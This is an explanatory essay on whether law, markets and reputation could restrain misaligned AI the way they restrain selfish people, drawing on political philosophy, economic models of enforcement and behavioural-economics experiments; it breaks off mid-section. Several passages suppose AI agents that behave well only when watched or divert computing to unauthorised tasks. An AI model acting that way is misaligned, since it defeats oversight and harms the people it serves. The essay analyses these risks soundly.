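# Shared human values as the hidden premise behind trusting selfish people and firms

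## What does it mean to say that trust in selfish people rests on shared values?

People live fairly safely among selfish strangers and profit-seeking firms. Law, competition and reputation restrain most of them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that the same arrangements could restrain AI systems, even those with unintended goals. One reply is that these arrangements work on people only because nearly everybody already has some empathy, a conscience, a habit of following norms and the same bodily needs. If that reply is right, the success of law and markets in restraining selfish people is weaker evidence that they could restrain AI than it seems.

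A couple leaves their baby for the evening with a sitter from an agency. They have met her once, and she is there for the money. The law gives them some protection because neglect and assault are crimes, and reputation gives them some because a sitter with bad reviews loses work. But a court acts only after the harm, and only if somebody can prove it, and a bad review depends on somebody finding out. The baby cannot report anything, so the sitter could leave it to scream behind a closed door, or give it something to make it sleep, with a fair chance that nobody would know.

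Other things protect the child. The sitter minds when a baby screams, and she would think badly of herself if she drugged it. She knows not to leave a baby on a balcony, though no contract mentions it. She gets cold and thirsty herself, so she can guess what is wrong, and she too would want to get out if the house filled with smoke. Most people bring these restraints to any dealing before law or payment comes into it, and this discussion calls them the moral baseline.

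The law is formal enforcement, which means punishment or compensation that police, courts, regulators or a written contract impose. Reviews are informal enforcement, which is what other people do without legal authority, such as blaming, gossiping, excluding someone or no longer calling them. Both penalize bad conduct, but only if somebody notices it. A sitter who keeps the rules only while she expects to lose more than she gains by breaking them is complying instrumentally. If she keeps them because breaking them would feel wrong even if nobody found out, she is following the norm intrinsically. The two kinds of sitter behave alike on most evenings, but differently when the camera breaks. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, adds that somebody who complies for instrumental reasons keeps looking for a breach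 that would benefit them.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between trust and reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust says that to trust people is to rely on them to be competent and willing, while being vulnerable to betrayal by them. An older version of the entry quotes Annette Baier, who held that people we merely relied on can disappoint us, while people we trusted can betray us. Parents who watched the sitter on a screen all evening might rely on her, but they would not trust her. Most parents do not watch, and it is hard to see how strangers could do much business together if they all had to watch each other.

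### The argument from selfish people to AI

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter, to make a usable application. An AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on websites or delegate work to other agents.

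The same glossary defines alignment as making or changing AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with the emphasis at present on behaviour. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) include the intentions and values of everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, as well as those of its designers. A misaligned agent is therefore one whose goals differ from those of the people it affects. Focusing on behaviour can miss this, because an agent that behaves well only when watched, like the sitter with her eye on the camera, still has misaligned goals.

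With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. People and firms pursue their own ends, which often conflict with the ends of those they deal with. They are misaligned.
2. Law, competition and reputation nevertheless make people and firms safe enough to live with.
3. Misaligned AI systems would also pursue ends of their own.
4. So law, competition and reputation could make misaligned AI systems safe enough to live with.

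Different writers rely on different checks. Kevin Lacker (2023), in *on the impossibility of ai alignment*, relies on competition. A customer knows far less about making shoes than Nike or Adidas, but can choose between them, and both want the customer's money. Lacker thinks that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, could limit one another's power if people gave them reasons to compete. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on law. It proposes a legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", which the state could dissolve and whose assets it could confiscate. Pierucci and colleagues would monitor agents as they work and attach rewards and sanctions to their conduct, so that complying is the agents' best option. They propose this because they doubt that training can guarantee good conduct once a capable system has formed its own goals.

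*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of the same idea. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. Diversion raises the return to the computing still used for production, which gives the agents a reason to return to production. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everybody, and such a loss reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agent's reward from diverting. This shared risk therefore weakens the incentive to return to production. Diversion stays relatively low under parameter values that Pinter obtained by asking frontier AI models, but values obtained this way offer little reassurance.

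### The missing premise

The step from people to AI needs something that the four lines leave out. After the second premise, that checks make people and firms safe enough to live with, one should add:

- 2b. Those whom the checks restrain already share a moral baseline.

Most people would not poison a customer even without law, competition and reputation to deter them. Everyday life is therefore evidence that these checks work on people who mostly share such values already. They may not work on beings without those values, just as a low fence that has held sheep for years may not hold goats. To conclude that the same checks would work on AI systems, one must assume either that AI systems share this baseline of values or that the checks would work as well without it.

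This does not prove that the checks would fail. The conclusion could still be true of AI, but it would need evidence of its own.

Checks also depend on the shared values of the people who enforce them. Most judges, police officers, witnesses and reviewers would be ashamed to take a bribe, and Byrnes even claims that institutions hold only because almost everyone follows norms intrinsically. If we replace the people being checked with AI systems but take for granted that honest humans still run the checks, we assume part of what we are trying to show.

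A defender might answer that good institutions never needed good people. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) gives the example of property rights, which leave people as greedy as they were but make stealing less worthwhile than buying. That seems right about property rights, but Chai uses the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution, which includes norms, conventions and customs as well as formal rules. Evidence that institutions restrain selfish people is therefore partly evidence about norms, which are one of the things in dispute.

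Legal writers disagree about how well the law's methods for governing humans would work for AI. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) treats the concerns behind alignment as close, and at times identical, to those that law has handled among humans for centuries. But it proposes letting AI systems learn from statutes and cases, which amounts to giving them norms. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) is more doubtful, because existing law developed to govern humans and their organisations. An AI agent might comply with all of it and still not behave prosocially, that is, make some sacrifice to benefit others.

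### Four parts of the baseline

Empathy responds to people we can see or hear. A babysitter wants to help a crying baby because the baby's distress is unpleasant to her too. Empathy prevents casual cruelty, and also the harm people do when another creature's suffering doesn't register with them. It is less useful at a distance, such as between a restaurant cook and a diner the cook may never see.

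Conscience prevents harms that enforcement misses because no one detects them. For example, a cook who drops a steak on the floor when nobody is around may still throw it away, which protects the diner but loses the steak and brings no financial gain. Byrnes attributes much of conscience to "approval reward", a proposed innate drive to act in ways that admired people would approve of, even when unobserved.

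People learn from norms what others expect of them. A well-meaning cook with no upbringing would not know to mention the nuts in the sauce, or that "help yourself" does not include the till. Employers can leave nearly everything out of their instructions because their employees learned it from the people they grew up among. Bystanders who hold a norm also tend to scold those who break it, and much informal enforcement starts this way.

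Common needs are a cruder basis for trust and require no goodwill. A cook and a diner both need clean water, breathable air and a street without gunfire, so even a callous cook has selfish reasons to oppose anything that would ruin these for everyone. An AI system needs electricity and hardware. A failed harvest would not damage it directly, although it would still need people to be fed for as long as they maintain its hardware.

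A person or an AI system can have some of these parts without the others. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and often impulsiveness. Someone with that pattern may have little empathy or conscience but still know the norms perfectly well and need clean water. An AI system might likewise know human norms in great detail without having anything that works like a conscience. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, lists things that humans share with each other but not with AI systems: bodies, genes, cognitive architectures and the processes by which a culture brings up its members. These differences give a reason to doubt that AI would have the baseline automatically, but they leave open whether people could build or train some of it in.

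### Sharing limits without sharing goals

"Shared values" can mean shared goals or shared limits on what people will do to reach their goals. Two restaurateurs on one street may each hope that the other goes bankrupt. They cut prices and steal each other's recipes, but neither sets fire to the other's kitchen or considers murder. They share limits even though their goals conflict. The baseline doesn't require people to want the same things, and the reply to the argument from selfish people is much more plausible if "shared values" means shared limits.

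The standard example of a misaligned AI is a machine that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines, as an extreme case, a group of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law meticulously, are kind and cooperative, and spend their own money on filling their garages with paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, as stamp collecting would be. He then supposes that the group grows by honest means until it has more power than all other groups combined, and that it still respects everyone's basic rights. Carlsmith still thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of loss from a massacre.

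The example depends heavily on the stipulation, and he is emphatic that he is not predicting AI systems of this kind. But it does show that living safely alongside AI might require less than making its goals match human ones, since respect for the limits would be most of what is needed. Something still has to keep those limits in place. In the picture of AI risk that Carlsmith attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, only hard power and ethics can do so, and AI systems would end up with all the power but no ethics.

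Carlsmith asks how much human hearts differ from one another, and he does not find the answer reassuring. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that a future that does not inherit human morality in reliable detail will contain almost nothing of worth. The reasoning is that two sets of values can agree in all the familiar cases but lead to very different outcomes when something pursues one of them to the extreme. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to humans too. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. The two groups have the same kinds of bodies and brains, think in similar ways and read each other's blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it.

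Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better than the paperclip machine, and he suspects that the test is the wrong one. People never had a common set of goals for social order to rest on. Order depended on checks and balances, hard limits on what any one person could do, and, in part, shared norms. This supports the argument from selfish people, since it means that agreement about ends is not what keeps the peace. But he does not think that a crowd of rival AI systems would be enough to protect people. If nearly all the power lies with agents who are indifferent to people, people should expect poor treatment, however evenly the agents are matched. Andy Matuschak (2023), in *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, raises the same doubt about Lacker's proposal. He sees no particular reason why a balance of power among competing superintelligences should benefit humans or spare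 them.

One reader, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that if every newcomer with different values made the existing population worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for it, and it does not seem to be. The reader would expect much the same of many AI agents at about human level, but thought it could go badly if the AI systems were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against humans. With that caveat, the reader comes close to granting the premise that trust rests on shared values. Newborn humans arrive with human drives, and other humans spend some twenty years bringing them into the culture.

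Misalignment is a matter of degree, and it also matters which values differ. The word "misaligned" covers a colleague who wants a different holiday rota, a competitor who wants one's firm to fail, and a man who would kill for a wallet. People are obviously misaligned in the way that colleagues and competitors are. An argument that moves from this fact to AI systems more like the man who would kill uses "misaligned" in two different senses.

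How much trust between people depends on shared values is an empirical question, and the answer could help either side. If most people would cheat whenever they were certain of not being caught, or would hurt a stranger if someone in a uniform ordered it, then trust already depends mostly on enforcement, and omitting the premise of shared values does little to weaken the argument. If communities keep order with hardly any police, shared values probably matter more. People without a conscience, especially those in power, provide a more direct test, as do firms, which have no feelings of their own but employ people who do.

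It is not yet known whether training can give an AI system anything that works like a conscience, or whether the systems now in use hold back where most people would. Copying adds a further difficulty, because a thousand copies of one system may all have the same fault, whereas people's faults differ. If AI systems do lack the values most people share, someone would have to find out whether law and markets can be made to work without those values, including where AI systems do part of the enforcing.

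## Could law alone govern people with no conscience?

If law alone could keep order among people with no conscience, the moral baseline would be helpful but unnecessary, and it would hardly matter that the argument from selfish people leaves it out. Political writers debated this question long before economists modeled it mathematically. Immanuel Kant, Adam Smith and James Madison, a main framer of the United States Constitution, each wrote passages that either side can quote.

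The question concerns a society of purely selfish people. They want money, safety and a long life, they can plan ahead, and they feel nothing when they hurt somebody. They are not malicious, since they would not give up a penny to do harm for its own sake. "Law alone" means that only formal enforcement restrains them. The difficulty is that their police, judges and lawmakers are the same kind of people.

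### Constitutions for knaves and devils

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorses a maxim of earlier political writers. It says that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should make it in his interest to serve the public. Hume calls the maxim "false in fact", because most people are more honest than that in private life. In politics, though, they act in parties, and a man whose own side applauds him soon stops minding what his opponents think, so honour restrains him much less. Assemblies also decide by majority, so once self-interest moves most of the members, the whole body acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

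Another reason for the maxim is caution. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* attributes this reason to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that even a few acts of knavery by politicians can do great harm. That is a good reason to guard against knaves, but it does not show that the safeguards would work if everyone were a knave.

Hume's example of a working constitution includes some honest people. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money and could have stripped the king of his powers one at a time. Hume thinks it held back because restraint suited most of its members. The crown had many offices to hand out, but in his account it also had help from the "honest and disinterested part of the house" in winning votes.

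Kant goes further than Hume in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even a race of devils could organise a state, as long as they can think. The task is to find a constitution under which their hostile intentions cancel out, so that they behave in public as if they had none. Kant is sure this is possible because nobody has to become a better person first. He even thinks that good constitutions produce good morals in a people, rather than the other way round. His devils are rather mild, though, since they want to stay alive and want general laws that will protect them, but each would secretly like an exemption.

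In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argues that each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and that its members should have personal motives to use them. Judges, for example, should not depend on the legislature for their pay. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. The state and federal governments would also check each other, and a large country would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress anyone. Madison says that such arrangements make up for "the defect of better motives", but he calls them auxiliary precautions and considers the government's dependence on the people the main control on it.

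Smith supplied the economic version in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he observes that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and baker's self-interest, not their benevolence. Self-interest explains well why the butcher sells meat, but less well why he doesn't steal a frail customer's purse when they are alone.

### What a fine has to do

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out the selfish person's decision as a calculation. If we ignore attitudes to risk, he offends when

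gain > probability of punishment × size of punishment.

Suppose a builder can save £1,000 by leaving the insulation out of a wall before he plasters over it, and the maximum fine is £5,000. If inspectors discover one such wall in ten, he expects to lose £500 in fines, so he leaves the insulation out. To deter him, they must discover more than one in five, because 20 per cent of £5,000 is £1,000, and that would mean cutting into a lot of finished walls.

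If the builder has a conscience, and knowing about the cold wall would bother him as much as losing £900, the fine only has to outweigh the remaining £100, and any detection rate above 2 per cent will deter him. A town of such builders would need only about a tenth as much detection. Its council might well conclude that fines keep builders honest, but the same fines and inspectors would not stop a builder who had no conscience.

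Becker pointed out that governments can spend less on detection if they raise the penalty. With a fine of £100,000, inspectors would need to find only slightly more than one bad wall in a hundred to deter builders from leaving out insulation. But a court cannot collect more than the builder owns, and a builder who already faces ruin for one missing layer has little more to lose by threatening the inspector as well. No fine is large enough to deter some offences, such as seizing the treasury and the courts together, because an offender who succeeded would have no punishment to fear afterwards.

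### The same writers on conscience

Smith did not think self-interest was enough to hold a society together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith* treats the idea that he believed in purely economic man as a caricature, and his earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), supports this. In it, Smith grants that a society could survive without affection, as merchants deal with each other at agreed prices, but not among people who were always ready to injure one another. Even robbers, he says, must refrain from robbing each other to have any society at all. Most of us feel little for strangers and have many chances to harm them, so Smith thinks that if people had no sense of guilt, a man would walk into a gathering as if into a den of lions. Later he writes that society would "crumble into nothing" if people did not generally revere the rules of conduct.

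He also thinks people punish out of outrage. When one man attacks another, the neighbours come running because the attack outrages them, and few of them have ever considered whether society needs justice to last. A purely selfish neighbour would stay indoors, because he would benefit just as much from attackers going to prison if somebody else took the risk of stopping them.

All this is a description of what restrains human beings. It does not prove that nothing else could restrain them.

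In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asks what any legal system must contain if people are to survive together. He starts from five facts. People can easily hurt each other. They are roughly equal, in that nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Their altruism is limited, the things they need are scarce, and they vary in foresight and strength of will. Hart derives from these facts what he calls the minimum content of natural law, a set of rules that restrict violence and protect property and promises. He stresses that the facts might have been different, and that a rule against killing would be of little use to animals with thick enough shells.

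Of the facts Hart lists, limited altruism bears most directly on conscience. Hart says that angels would not need rules against harming each other, and that such rules would be impossible with devils. Kant reaches the opposite conclusion about devils, but he has a different kind in mind. His devils want to live, while Hart's are prepared to destroy others whatever the harm to themselves, and it is hard to see what a court could threaten them with. The purely selfish person is much more like Kant's devil than Hart's, so the two may not disagree about that person.

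Hart holds that law cannot coerce everybody, because enough people must accept the rules voluntarily to supply the force that makes the others obey. These people need not act from conscience, since Hart allows other motives, such as long-term interest, tradition, or the wish to do as others do. They also need not be fair, as in slave-owning societies, where the dominant group used the law to protect its own members and subdue everyone else.

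A week after his essay on rival ambitions, Madison, in *Federalist, no. 55*, defended the plan for a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members. Critics feared that somebody would buy them. Madison pointed to institutional safeguards, since members would face election every two years, the state legislatures would watch them, and they could not take offices created during their own term. But he also appealed to character. The Congress that ran the revolutionary war was smaller, met in secret and did not answer to the voters at large, yet he says nobody corrupted it. He concluded that republican government presupposes good qualities in people more than any other form does. Madison was trying to get a constitution ratified, and he may have been flattering his readers. Still, he would hardly have needed to appeal to character if rival ambitions were enough to prevent corruption.

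Commerce raises the same problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that virtually every commercial transaction involves some trust, certainly any transaction that takes time. The homeowner pays her builder long before the first cold winter, when she will find out whether he did the work properly. She could hire someone to watch him, and someone else to watch the watcher, but the wall would soon cost more than it was worth. Arrow added that trust is hard to buy, because anyone who has to pay for it already has doubts about what she is getting.

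Buchanan, who also recommended assuming that politicians are knaves, suggested that markets need an "exchange culture", in which people act as if they understood that trade benefits both sides. He reported that Western visitors to the former Soviet Union found this culture missing, but visitors' impressions are weak evidence, and those countries had other problems. Some of what Arrow calls trust may also be only reliance. The homeowner may be able to rely on a selfish builder if the builder wants to work for her neighbours and they would hear about the wall.

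### Who enforces?

Kant had stated the main difficulty himself in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), eleven years before he wrote about devils. People exempt themselves from the law when they can, so they need a master who will force them to obey. But the master can only be another human being, who needs a master too. Kant concluded that a complete solution is impossible. Coming close would take a correct idea of a constitution, long experience and, beyond these, a good will ready to accept such a constitution. His later essay drops the requirement of good will and relies on setting powers against each other, much as Madison does, but it does not explain what would stop those powers from colluding.

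In a toy model of the problem, somebody reports the missing insulation, and the case passes through five officials: an inspector, his supervisor, a prosecutor, a judge and the bailiff who collects the fine. Each of them can end the case, and will do so for a small bribe unless he is honest. If each official is honest with probability *h*, independently of the others, the case survives with probability *h*⁵. To deter the builder, the detection rate multiplied by *h*⁵ must exceed 20 per cent.

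| Share of officials who are honest | Cases that survive | Detection rate needed to deter the builder |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | above 21% |
| 90% | 59% | above 34% |
| 50% | 3% | no rate is high enough |

If half the officials are honest, a builder who is certain that somebody will report him still expects to pay only about £156. He already profits from building bad walls once fewer than about 72 per cent of officials are honest, even if every bad wall comes to light. How one reads Hume's maxim therefore matters, because a system can cope well with the possibility that any given official is a knave and still collapse if a third of them are.

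The model is crude, and in one respect too pessimistic. A bribe of £4,900 would deter the builder almost as well as the fine, and an official who knew he was the only corrupt one in the chain might demand that much. If several officials are corrupt, though, the builder can bargain for a smaller bribe. Worse, officials who live on bribes have a reason to accuse innocent builders too, and a builder who must pay whether or not he installs the insulation has no financial reason to install it.

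Adding a second chain helps a great deal when most officials are already honest. Madison said that dividing power between state and federal governments gives the people a "double security". If either of two independent chains can punish the builder, the chance that at least one case survives rises from 59 to 83 per cent when 90 per cent of officials are honest, but only from 3 to 6 per cent when half are.

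### Can selfish enforcers restrain each other?

Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and to take the job or the pension away from those caught accepting bribes. The builder would never offer more than the £5,000 he stands to lose. If one corrupt inspector in ten is caught, the inspector will refuse the bribe as long as his job, over all the years he has left in it, is worth over £50,000 more to him than his next best option. They also considered letting successful enforcers keep the fines. An inspector who is entitled to £5,000 for a conviction has no reason to drop the case for less, but he does have a reason to prosecute innocent builders.

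The proposal assumes that somebody can discover bribery reasonably often and will report it truthfully. It also assumes that officials are patient, since a future pension does not deter an inspector who needs cash tonight. And the paymaster has to dismiss the guilty rather than sell them protection, which brings back Kant's question about the master. The scheme does reduce the number of honest people needed, because a few people at the top who cannot be bought might keep a large, selfish staff in order. But if nobody at the top is honest, higher salaries only make the jobs more valuable to sell.

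Game theorists have an answer that needs no top. Take two traders who deal with each other again and again. An honest deal is worth £300 to each of them. One who cheats gets £500 this time, but after that neither trusts the other, and every later deal is worth £100. Let *d* be the weight that a trader gives to the next deal compared with the present one. Honesty pays if

300/(1 − *d*) ≥ 500 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*),

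which comes to *d* ≥ ½. Two traders with no conscience will deal honestly for as long as the next deal matters at least half as much to them as this one.

The general result is the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on him. The punishers need not be good people either, because a player who fails to punish a cheat can be punished next. Partha Dasgupta describes something similar in *A Matter of Trust*, where he defines social capital as networks of people who trust one another to keep promises because they mutually enforce their agreements. He warns that the wrong kind of network can send an economy backwards.

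This theorem is the best support there is for Kant's claim about devils, but its conditions are demanding. The traders must find out about cheating soon enough to react, and bad insulation can stay hidden for twenty years. They must also be patient and not know when their dealings will end. If both know which deal is the last, each will cheat on it. Neither then has anything to gain by being honest in the deal before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. They also need to agree on what counts as cheating and whom to punish for it. Finally, "almost any outcome" includes protection rackets and hereditary tyrannies as well as the rule of law, so the theorem shows that a decent order among devils is possible but gives little reason to expect one.

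The traders also have to need each other. A trader who could take the other's whole stock by force would not care about losing future deals. In his discussion of rough equality, Hart says that if some people were vastly stronger than the rest, sanctions against them could not succeed, and the weak would have to live under the protection of the strong on the best terms they could get.

In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast applied this kind of reasoning to constitutions. In his model, a ruler needs the support of only one of two groups of citizens to stay in power, so he robs one and buys the other's support with part of the proceeds. But if both groups would resist a violation of either's rights, he would lose office by committing one, so he obeys the constitution out of self-interest. The written document helps by defining what counts as a violation, so each group can expect the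 other to react to one. On this account, a constitution can be self-enforcing even without an honest authority above the ruler.

The citizens must be able to see the violation and agree that it is one. The favoured group must value its future safety more than its share of the loot. Most importantly, each group must be confident that the other will act. None of this strictly requires a conscience, because people without one can still share an expectation about what others will do.

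Weingast treats each group as a single player, but a real group consists of people who decide separately whether to join a protest. One more person in a crowd of a hundred thousand makes almost no difference to the outcome, and he may get shot. People who are furious about an injustice go anyway, like Smith's neighbours. Purely selfish citizens would go only if staying home were more dangerous, which would require others to know who had stayed home and to gain from punishing them.

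## How selfish are people when nobody can punish them?

The builder and the bribable officials were assumed to be selfish. Since the 1980s, economists have tested how selfish real people are by having volunteers play simple games with strangers for small sums of money. Most of the games are anonymous, so a player who keeps everything loses no friends and faces no legal penalty. If nearly everyone kept everything, that would suggest that the moral baseline is weak and that enforcement is already the main thing keeping strangers safe from each other.

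### The games

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player £10 and lets her pass any part of it to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish first player would keep it all.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, such as £7 for herself and £3 for the other player, and if he rejects the split, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept a penny, because it is more than nothing, and a purely selfish proposer who expects this would offer only a penny. Real proposers may offer more out of kindness or because they fear a refusal, so their offers measure generosity less cleanly than gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

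In a common version of the public goods game, four players get 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for money, and each decides in private how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each finishes with 32 tokens. But a token in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it, so a player who keeps her 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs finishes with 44. A purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do, and four such players finish with 20 each.

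Some versions let players fine each other afterwards, typically by paying one token to destroy three of another player's. A purely selfish player wouldn't do this in the last round because she would get nothing back. The others know this, so they ignore the threat and don't contribute. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as it did for the two traders who knew which deal was their last, so selfish players never punish or contribute.

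### Giving money to a stranger

Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred published experiments in *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011). On average, dictators gave 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent gave nothing, as the selfish model predicts, while 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything.

Some of this giving is probably for show. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) arranged the game so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) hid the experiment itself. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who claimed to be in a hurry gave people casino chips he said he could no longer use, while a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips with the stranger, even when the man mentioned that they could. People who knew they were in an experiment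 gave about as much as dictators in a laboratory do.

The study was small, and few people would think the situation called for sharing. Someone who finds a banknote in the street doesn't usually split it with whoever is standing nearby, or feel guilty about keeping it. So the result is good evidence that people rarely share a windfall with a stranger unasked, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would rob him.

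In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, John List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. About 70 per cent of dictators gave something. In another version, dictators could also take up to $5 from the other player. Only about 10 per cent then gave anything, and more than 40 per cent took all they could. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that giving fell when taking was possible. Engel had reported that the option to take had no significant effect. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the experiments and found a significant effect that was large enough to matter, but otherwise confirmed Engel's results.

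List also ran a version in which both players first had to work for their money. About two-thirds of those dictators gave nothing but also took none of what the other player had earned, though nobody would have punished them for taking it. This sort of restraint matters more than generosity for living safely among strangers. For example, a diner relies on the cook not to serve a steak that fell on the floor.

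### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a way of writing motives like these as a formula. Their player wants money but also dislikes inequality, whether she has less than the other player or more. If she ends up with *x* and he ends up with *y*, her satisfaction is

U = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α is how much each pound she is behind bothers her, and β is how much each pound she is ahead bothers her. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. For a purely selfish player, both are zero.

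Suppose she is a dictator with £10 who gives away *g*, which is at most half. She keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*, so

U = (10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*.

A person divides £10 between herself and someone else, and each pound by which she ends up ahead bothers her as much as losing β pounds. Giving away a pound leaves her a pound poorer but narrows the gap by two, so she gives only if β is greater than ½. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her and an equal split is worth 5, so she shares equally. If β is 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7, and she gives nothing. She never gives more than half, because she would then be both poorer and behind the other person.

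The formula also explains why people reject money in the ultimatum game. A responder with an α of 1 who is offered £3 out of £10 would end up £4 behind, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to him and he would rather have nothing. He accepts anything above about £3.33. A completely selfish proposer who knew this would offer him £3.34, which would look quite generous.

The formula describes dictators only roughly. It predicts that they give either nothing or half (unless β is exactly ½), but nearly half of the dictators in Engel's data gave some other amount. It also can't account for List's results. Only the final sums count in the formula, so a dictator with a β above ½ should give just as much when she could take money instead, but most of List's givers stopped giving when they had that option. They seem to have been responding to what a decent person would do in that situation, which is closer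 to following a norm than to having a fixed taste for equality. Once they could take money, merely keeping their own may have looked decent enough.

### The ultimatum game outside universities

Most of the early players were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Their paper, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), reported that the purely selfish model failed in every one. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The average in industrial societies is about 44 per cent.

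The Machiguenga came closest to the selfish model. Their most common offer was 15 per cent, and responders accepted nearly all the low offers. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people turned down even some offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

Much of the variation correlated with how much people traded in markets and how much they gained from working with others outside the family. Lamelara crews can't catch a whale without cooperating, and they divide the meat by detailed rules, while Machiguenga families mostly farm on their own. In a second round of studies, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues measured market integration by how much of its food a household bought rather than grew or hunted. A larger share of bought food predicted higher offers, and belonging to a world religion such as Islam or Christianity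 independently predicted them too.

The correlation doesn't prove that markets make people fair, because fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. *Social preferences across different populations*, which pools ultimatum and dictator experiments, also notes that Engel found that players in dictator games gave more in less developed countries, which seems to contradict the finding about markets.

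Henrich doesn't regard the low offers as evidence of general selfishness. He argues that games with cash and anonymous partners bring out the norms people use in markets, not their generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who gives a stranger little has more left for his relatives. Henrich reports finding no closer match to the selfish model than chimpanzees, which don't reject low offers.

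If he is right, people learn much of their fairness towards strangers, partly by living with markets. This would partly support Kant's belief that good constitutions produce good morals. We could also learn little from the honest behaviour of today's traders about how markets would affect someone who took part in them without learning these norms.

### Punishing the wrong people

When people play the public goods game repeatedly without punishment, they usually contribute around half of their money at first and less in later rounds. Letting players punish each other can stop this decline. Many pay to fine those who contribute little, even in the last round, when they can't gain from it. These players resemble Smith's neighbours, who came running because an attack outraged them.

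Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with comparable groups in 16 places around the world. When players could punish each other, they contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston, 17.7 in Copenhagen, 11.7 in Samara and 9.9 in Muscat, according to a summary in Gächter and Schulz (2016), *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*. *Anti-social Punishment*, a forum post about the study, lists seven cities where the chance to punish made more or less no difference to contributions, including Athens, Istanbul and Minsk.

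Punishment failed in these places because people also punished contributors. Andrews, in *Who punishes*, defines this antisocial punishment as fining somebody who gave at least as much as the punisher. In some of the groups, high contributors were punished as much as low ones, and Herrmann and colleagues found that this could cancel out the benefit of punishment. Revenge may explain some of it, since players who have just been fined can guess that the generous players did it. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law, but a comparison of 16 groups can't show whether bad institutions cause the spite or result from it.

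The players in Boston and Muscat had the same power to punish under the same rules, but they differed in whom they thought deserved punishment. That fits the earlier suspicion that informal enforcement depends on the enforcers' values as well as their power to punish.

### Lying about a die

Honesty doesn't require giving money away, so a fairer test of the baseline is whether people lie or steal when they could get away with it. Gächter and Schulz asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice under a cup and report the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. The students sat in isolated booths, and nobody could find out what they had really rolled (University of Nottingham, *Society can have a strong influence on how honest we are*, 2016).

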